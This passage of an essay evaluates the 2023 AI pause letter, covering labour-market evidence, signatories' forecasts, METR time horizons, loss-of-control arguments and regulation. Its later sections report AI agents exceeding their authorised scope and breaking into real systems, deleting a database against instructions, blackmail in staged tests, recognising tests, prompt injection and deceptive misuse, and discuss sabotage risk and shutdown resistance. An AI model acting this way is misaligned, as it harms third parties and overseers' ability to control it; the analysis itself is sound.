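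*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that any average effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours through 2024 was smaller than 1% in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including software development, teaching and accounting. The study linked a survey of about 25,000 workers to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, before and after the tools arrived. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time.

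In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, used the US government's monthly household survey to measure how fast the mix of occupations across the whole American labour market had changed since ChatGPT's launch. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and the trend had begun before ChatGPT. A Yale analysis in October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

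These results can be reconciled. Workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a large fall in their employment barely changes the national total. The Danish study covers workers of all ages, and its data end before AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, were widely used.

AI agents may well affect jobs more than chatbots did. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) examined 34.8 million American job postings and estimated each firm's exposure from how closely its share price moved with the use of AI agents. Firms one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months, and the difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general did not predict growth in postings once the paper accounted for agents. Share prices are an indirect measure of exposure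 because they move for many reasons, but the lower growth in non-senior postings fits the payroll data.

Freelancers might be expected to feel the effects first. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies profit from that conclusion, and it doesn't rule out less work for other freelancers.

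### Counting layoffs

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported in December 2026. That is about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so layoffs attributed to AI are about 0.3% of the total.

The pace rose steeply over the period the average covers. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, had counted only about 72,000 cuts attributed to AI by the end of 2025. If the two counts are comparable, the pace in 2026 was nearly 14,000 a month, which is still less than 1% of all layoffs.

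Companies' explanations for layoffs can overstate or understate AI's role. An executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. Some firms also cut staff because they expect AI to do the work later. But blaming AI invites bad publicity. When New York State added a question about automation to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025, no employer ticked the box in the first months. More importantly, these explanations don't cover companies that stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off, and the payroll data suggest that much of the effect comes from this drop in hiring.

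The count would change the overall picture only if it were far too low. US unemployment was 3.5% in the month of the letter and 4.4% in December 2025, and AI is at most one of several causes of the rise. Nobody could have tested a warning about "all the jobs" by then. We score the employment claim as partly borne out on direction and size, because AI had probably begun to reduce hiring of young people in occupations exposed to it, but the effect was tiny compared with the letter's wording. Evidence from 2026 strengthens the case for that effect but doesn't change our score.

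Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to shift power from workers to companies rather than cause mass unemployment. The Danish study offers slight evidence of this, since only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains showed up in their pay. But the productivity gains were small, and pay is only one measure of power.

### The signatories' own forecasts

In July 2023 Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI, told analysts at the bank UBS that outsourced coders in India, up to a fairly senior grade, "will be gone in the next year or two", CNBC reported. This did not happen. India's technology industry employed about 5.8 million people in early 2025, up from a year earlier, according to its trade body, Nasscom. Mostaque also predicted in 2023 that there would be no human programmers in five years, which can't be tested until 2028. However, the Stanford economists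 found that by July 2025 employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen almost 20% from its late-2022 peak.

Andrew Yang made his best-known forecast before the letter, during his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. He warned that one in three American workers was at risk of losing their job to new technology within 12 years, or by about 2030. The forecast can't be tested yet, and workers can be "at risk" without losing their jobs, but losses on that scale had not begun by the end of 2025.

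Musk made the most sweeping prediction but for a long time gave no date. In November 2023 he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, "There will come a point where no job is needed." Two years later he said work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. Neither prediction can be tested yet.

Daron Acemoglu signed the same letter but expected much less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he started from the exposure figures of Eloundou and colleagues and cut them down step by step:

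productivity gain ≈ exposed share of tasks × share worth automating × average cost saving

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that 19.9% of tasks, weighted by economic value, are exposed to AI. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks within ten years and would save 14.4% of costs on each. Multiplying the three figures gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade.

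His forecast runs to about 2034, so it can't be tested yet either, though he would have expected the small employment effects through 2025. We suspect the forecast will prove too low, because the 23% comes from a study of computer vision and the estimate of cost savings comes from experiments with early AI assistants, which could do far less than the agents of 2026.

### Institutions for economic disruption

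The letter also called for "well-resourced institutions for coping with the dramatic economic and political disruptions" that AI would cause. We know of no country that had created such an institution for economic disruption by the end of 2025. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research hub in the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on workers. In November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a bill requiring companies to report layoffs caused by AI, but Congress had not passed it by the end of the year. These measures would help count the affected workers but would not retrain them or replace their income. The closest existing American model, a programme that retrained workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, has been closed to new groups of workers since July 2022.

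## Loss of control

The Future of Life Institute wrote in its letter that nobody, "not even their creators", could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the AI systems of early 2023. It also warned of nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Evidence can settle the first claim because it described existing systems. The warning was about systems nobody had built, and "eventually" set no deadline, so it could not be tested by the end of 2025, although events can still strengthen or weaken the argument behind it.

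### The argument

Several books and papers cited in the letter's footnotes make that argument, though the letter itself does not. The argument is roughly as follows. AI systems will come to exceed people in abilities that help in gaining power, such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Developers shape a system by rewarding behaviour that looks right to them, which does not guarantee that it will have the aims they intended. A capable system with different aims would tend to resist correction, since almost any aim is harder to achieve if the system is switched off. Developers who see the danger will continue because their rivals will.

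Tegmark gave Albergotti a shorter version of the argument in September 2023, citing Alan Turing's 1951 view that people should expect to lose control once machines outsmart them. It leaves out the machines' aims, which much of the disagreement is about.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that the letter cites, puts numbers on the steps. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it would become feasible to build such systems by 2070, and 80% that there would be strong incentives to do so. He put the chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones at 40%. He then gave 65% to some systems seeking power in highly damaging ways, 40% to this ending with humanity losing power altogether, and 95% to that outcome being a catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the overall probability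 is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. His original estimate depends heavily on the two 40% figures, and doubling both would quadruple it to about 20%.

### Will AI outstrip human abilities?

The most serious objection to this step is that progress on tasks whose answers a computer can check may not carry over to judgement, which anyone trying to gain power would need. AI improves fastest on those tasks because developers can train on them in bulk.

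The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gives an AI agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the same tasks. The time a professional needs is the length of the task. METR then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures, which is equivalent to the following, using the notation of a note on modelling choices by METR (2026):

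chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time is shorter, and would be a quarter of h if β were 1. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours.

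METR puts GPT-4's time horizon at about five minutes. The highest value it had published by the end of 2025 was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, according to *The Autonomous Frontier* (Zero Shot Press, 2026). METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is nearly 500 times GPT-4's time horizon.

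The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the time horizons themselves. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January 2026 set and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

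Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started in the easier range, so the early gains look more impressive than they were.

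Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of tasks their models complete 80% of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while those based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long. METR's November tests also included work that calls for judgement. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor, who had criticised the letter in 2023, said this did not surprise him. But Faisal reports that the best model came close to METR's standard, whereas every model had fallen clearly below it a year earlier.

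AI has also begun to speed up its own development. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR attributed most of the gain to AI doing research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot properly check these findings.

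AI had not surpassed people in every area by the end of 2025, and still has not. But the objection about judgement now looks more like a reason to expect delays than to expect progress to stop.

### Can developers set a system's aims?

Most AI models usually do what people ask. A sceptic can reasonably argue that their failures are ordinary software faults, which developers will fix as they have fixed others. The strength of this argument depends on whether developers can understand, predict and control their models, so evidence on this question is also relevant to the letter's claim that in 2023 they could not reliably do so.

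The developers agree with the letter that they do not understand their own systems. Altman said in May 2024 that OpenAI had not solved interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Researchers have made some progress. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it, but their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

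The letter overstated how unpredictable AI systems are. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which the letter cites, describes forecasting the model's average error in predicting text from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI could not forecast every skill or fault this way.

Developers could not reliably control their AI systems. A month before the letter, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI's checks before release had not prevented this. That July, Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after xAI changed its instructions, and a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told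 it to change nothing. Models from several companies also used blackmail in staged tests that year, though the testers had designed the scenarios to leave few alternatives.

The letter's claim about 2023 was right about understanding and control and partly right about prediction. None of these cases amounts to loss of control in the larger sense, since people noticed the failures and could still correct or withdraw the systems. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by 96 experts, found that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for such a loss of control. The second edition, in February 2026, reached the same conclusion but added that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested. Bengio, who chaired both editions, had signed the letter and so had no obvious reason to play down the danger.

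### Incidents and reviews in 2026

In 2026 models began to affect people who had not chosen to use them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security tests. A partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, then connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

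A faulty set-up played a smaller part in the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were switched off for the test.

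OpenAI's own research infrastructure was breached on 19 July during tests of models' ability to exploit software flaws, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which links to OpenAI's account. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), given at a September hearing titled "Rogue AI", addressed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

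Drawing on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This supports the view that developers can fix faults once they know about them. But the figures come from a product launch, and a perfect score on one test cannot rule out other kinds of failure.

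In the cases that Anthropic and OpenAI have described in detail, the models seem to have pursued an assigned task too hard, with no sign of a plan to gain power. The incidents are therefore weak evidence for the most alarming version of the argument and better evidence for a milder one, in which a capable agent exceeds its authorised scope to finish its task.

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from models acting on their own "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. The following year, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR again thought the risk was probably low, still mainly because the models' abilities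 were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The second review was fairly brief, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, although it redacted nothing. Most importantly, METR's reassurance relied both times on the models' limited abilities, and this reason is weakening as the time horizon has risen from a few hours to about a week. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents could not have withstood a determined effort by their company to shut them down, but it expected this to become less certain within months.

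### Competition, and the critics' alternative

Events since 2023 support the claim that competition makes it hard for labs to stop. No lab undertook the pause requested in the letter, and the partial pauses of 2026 were short. They do show, however, that a leading company can delay a training run despite competition.

Narayanan and Kapoor had another reason for thinking a pause could not work. In AI Snake Oil they pointed out that language models were cheap to build compared with nuclear weapons, that the know-how was already widespread, and that a compressed model could run on a 2020 laptop. They offered this as an objection to the letter, but if AI is that hard to contain, that strengthens the letter's concern about whether anyone could stop it later.

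Their main complaint was that talk of losing control distracted from security flaws in existing products. They warned that attackers could trick AI assistants into revealing personal data or taking harmful actions, and that this would need no leap in the models' abilities. Events in 2025 proved them right. In June researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract a company's data by sending a single email, without anyone clicking on it. In November Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, after telling it falsely that the work was defensive testing. OpenAI conceded in December that such manipulation of AI agents may never be fully solved.

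Through 2025, people misusing AI did more documented harm than AI acting against its developers' wishes. But there is less need to choose between better security and better control than the critics implied. In 2026, the agents that got into other people's systems exploited the kind of weakness a human attacker would, and limiting what an agent can reach protects against both kinds of harm.

### The signatories' forecasts

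Tegmark told Albergotti that the forecasting site Metaculus predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2026, a forecast sometimes attributed to Tegmark himself. He said he did not know when AGI would happen, though he thought it "quite likely that we're very close". Early in the interview he used AGI to mean mastering language well enough to fool a person, which he said GPT-4 had already done. Later he used it to mean machines that do AI research better than people. The 2026 forecast could not be tested by the end of 2025. By the second, stricter meaning, it had not come true by early December 2026, since METR could use none of the evaluations that AI had designed for it.

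Musk gave a more definite date. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". That did not happen. The best AI agents of late 2025 failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and in January 2026 Musk moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

Bengio wrote in August 2023 that human-level AI was probably 5 to 20 years away, an estimate that can't be tested before 2028. He had earlier told Australia's ABC that there was about a 20% chance that AI would turn out catastrophically. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) saying that superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. These last two predictions can't be tested yet either.

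Gary Marcus signed the letter but doubted that AI was close to human-level intelligence. He correctly forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2025. That year, he also dismissed METR's chart as hardly making sense in *The latest AI scaling graph*. Fithian and Naam have since given good reasons to read the chart cautiously. But the growth it shows has accelerated, from doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 to doubling every three or four months.

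### What became of the letter's other demands

The letter's demand for shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, has been partly met. By the end of 2025, most of the leading companies had written their own protocols. The closest to a shared protocol is the European Union's voluntary code of practice of July 2025, which calls for outside evaluators in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish their protocols but does not require an audit.

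Outside reviews have become more common, though they depend on the companies' consent. In 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as well as Anthropic's risk report (METR, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies at once but tried to avoid inviting comparisons between them. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and had no veto over their published analysis, according to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026). METR's reviews fall well short of saying that the systems are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard set by the letter.

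Europe, unlike the United States, has created a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Since August 2025, its developer has had to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023. Both institutes still test models, but neither can order a company to change one. In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from their names. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, creates a state oversight office and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Federal legislation could still override state laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill by Anthropic that would have displaced much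 state law.

The letter's demand that governments track AI models and "large pools of computational capability" has been partly met. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 1e26 FLOP and about very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok-3, whose training exceeded that threshold. The EU still requires developers to notify the Commission when a model passes 1e25 FLOP, but this rule does not cover computing clusters.

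There has been less progress on liability. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) complained in *The Pause Letter* that companies faced little or no liability when people misused their systems to cause harm. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. A broader directive on defective products covers software, including AI, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. In the United States, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed in May 2025, and the parties later settled. The demand for liability had not been met by the end of 2025, though the directive on defective products will meet part of it.

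Governments have funded some safety research. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI institute, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research with several partners. Canada promised its own institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. These sums pay for work that barely existed in 2023, but they are small for a problem on the scale the letter described, so its demand for "robust" funding has been only partly met.
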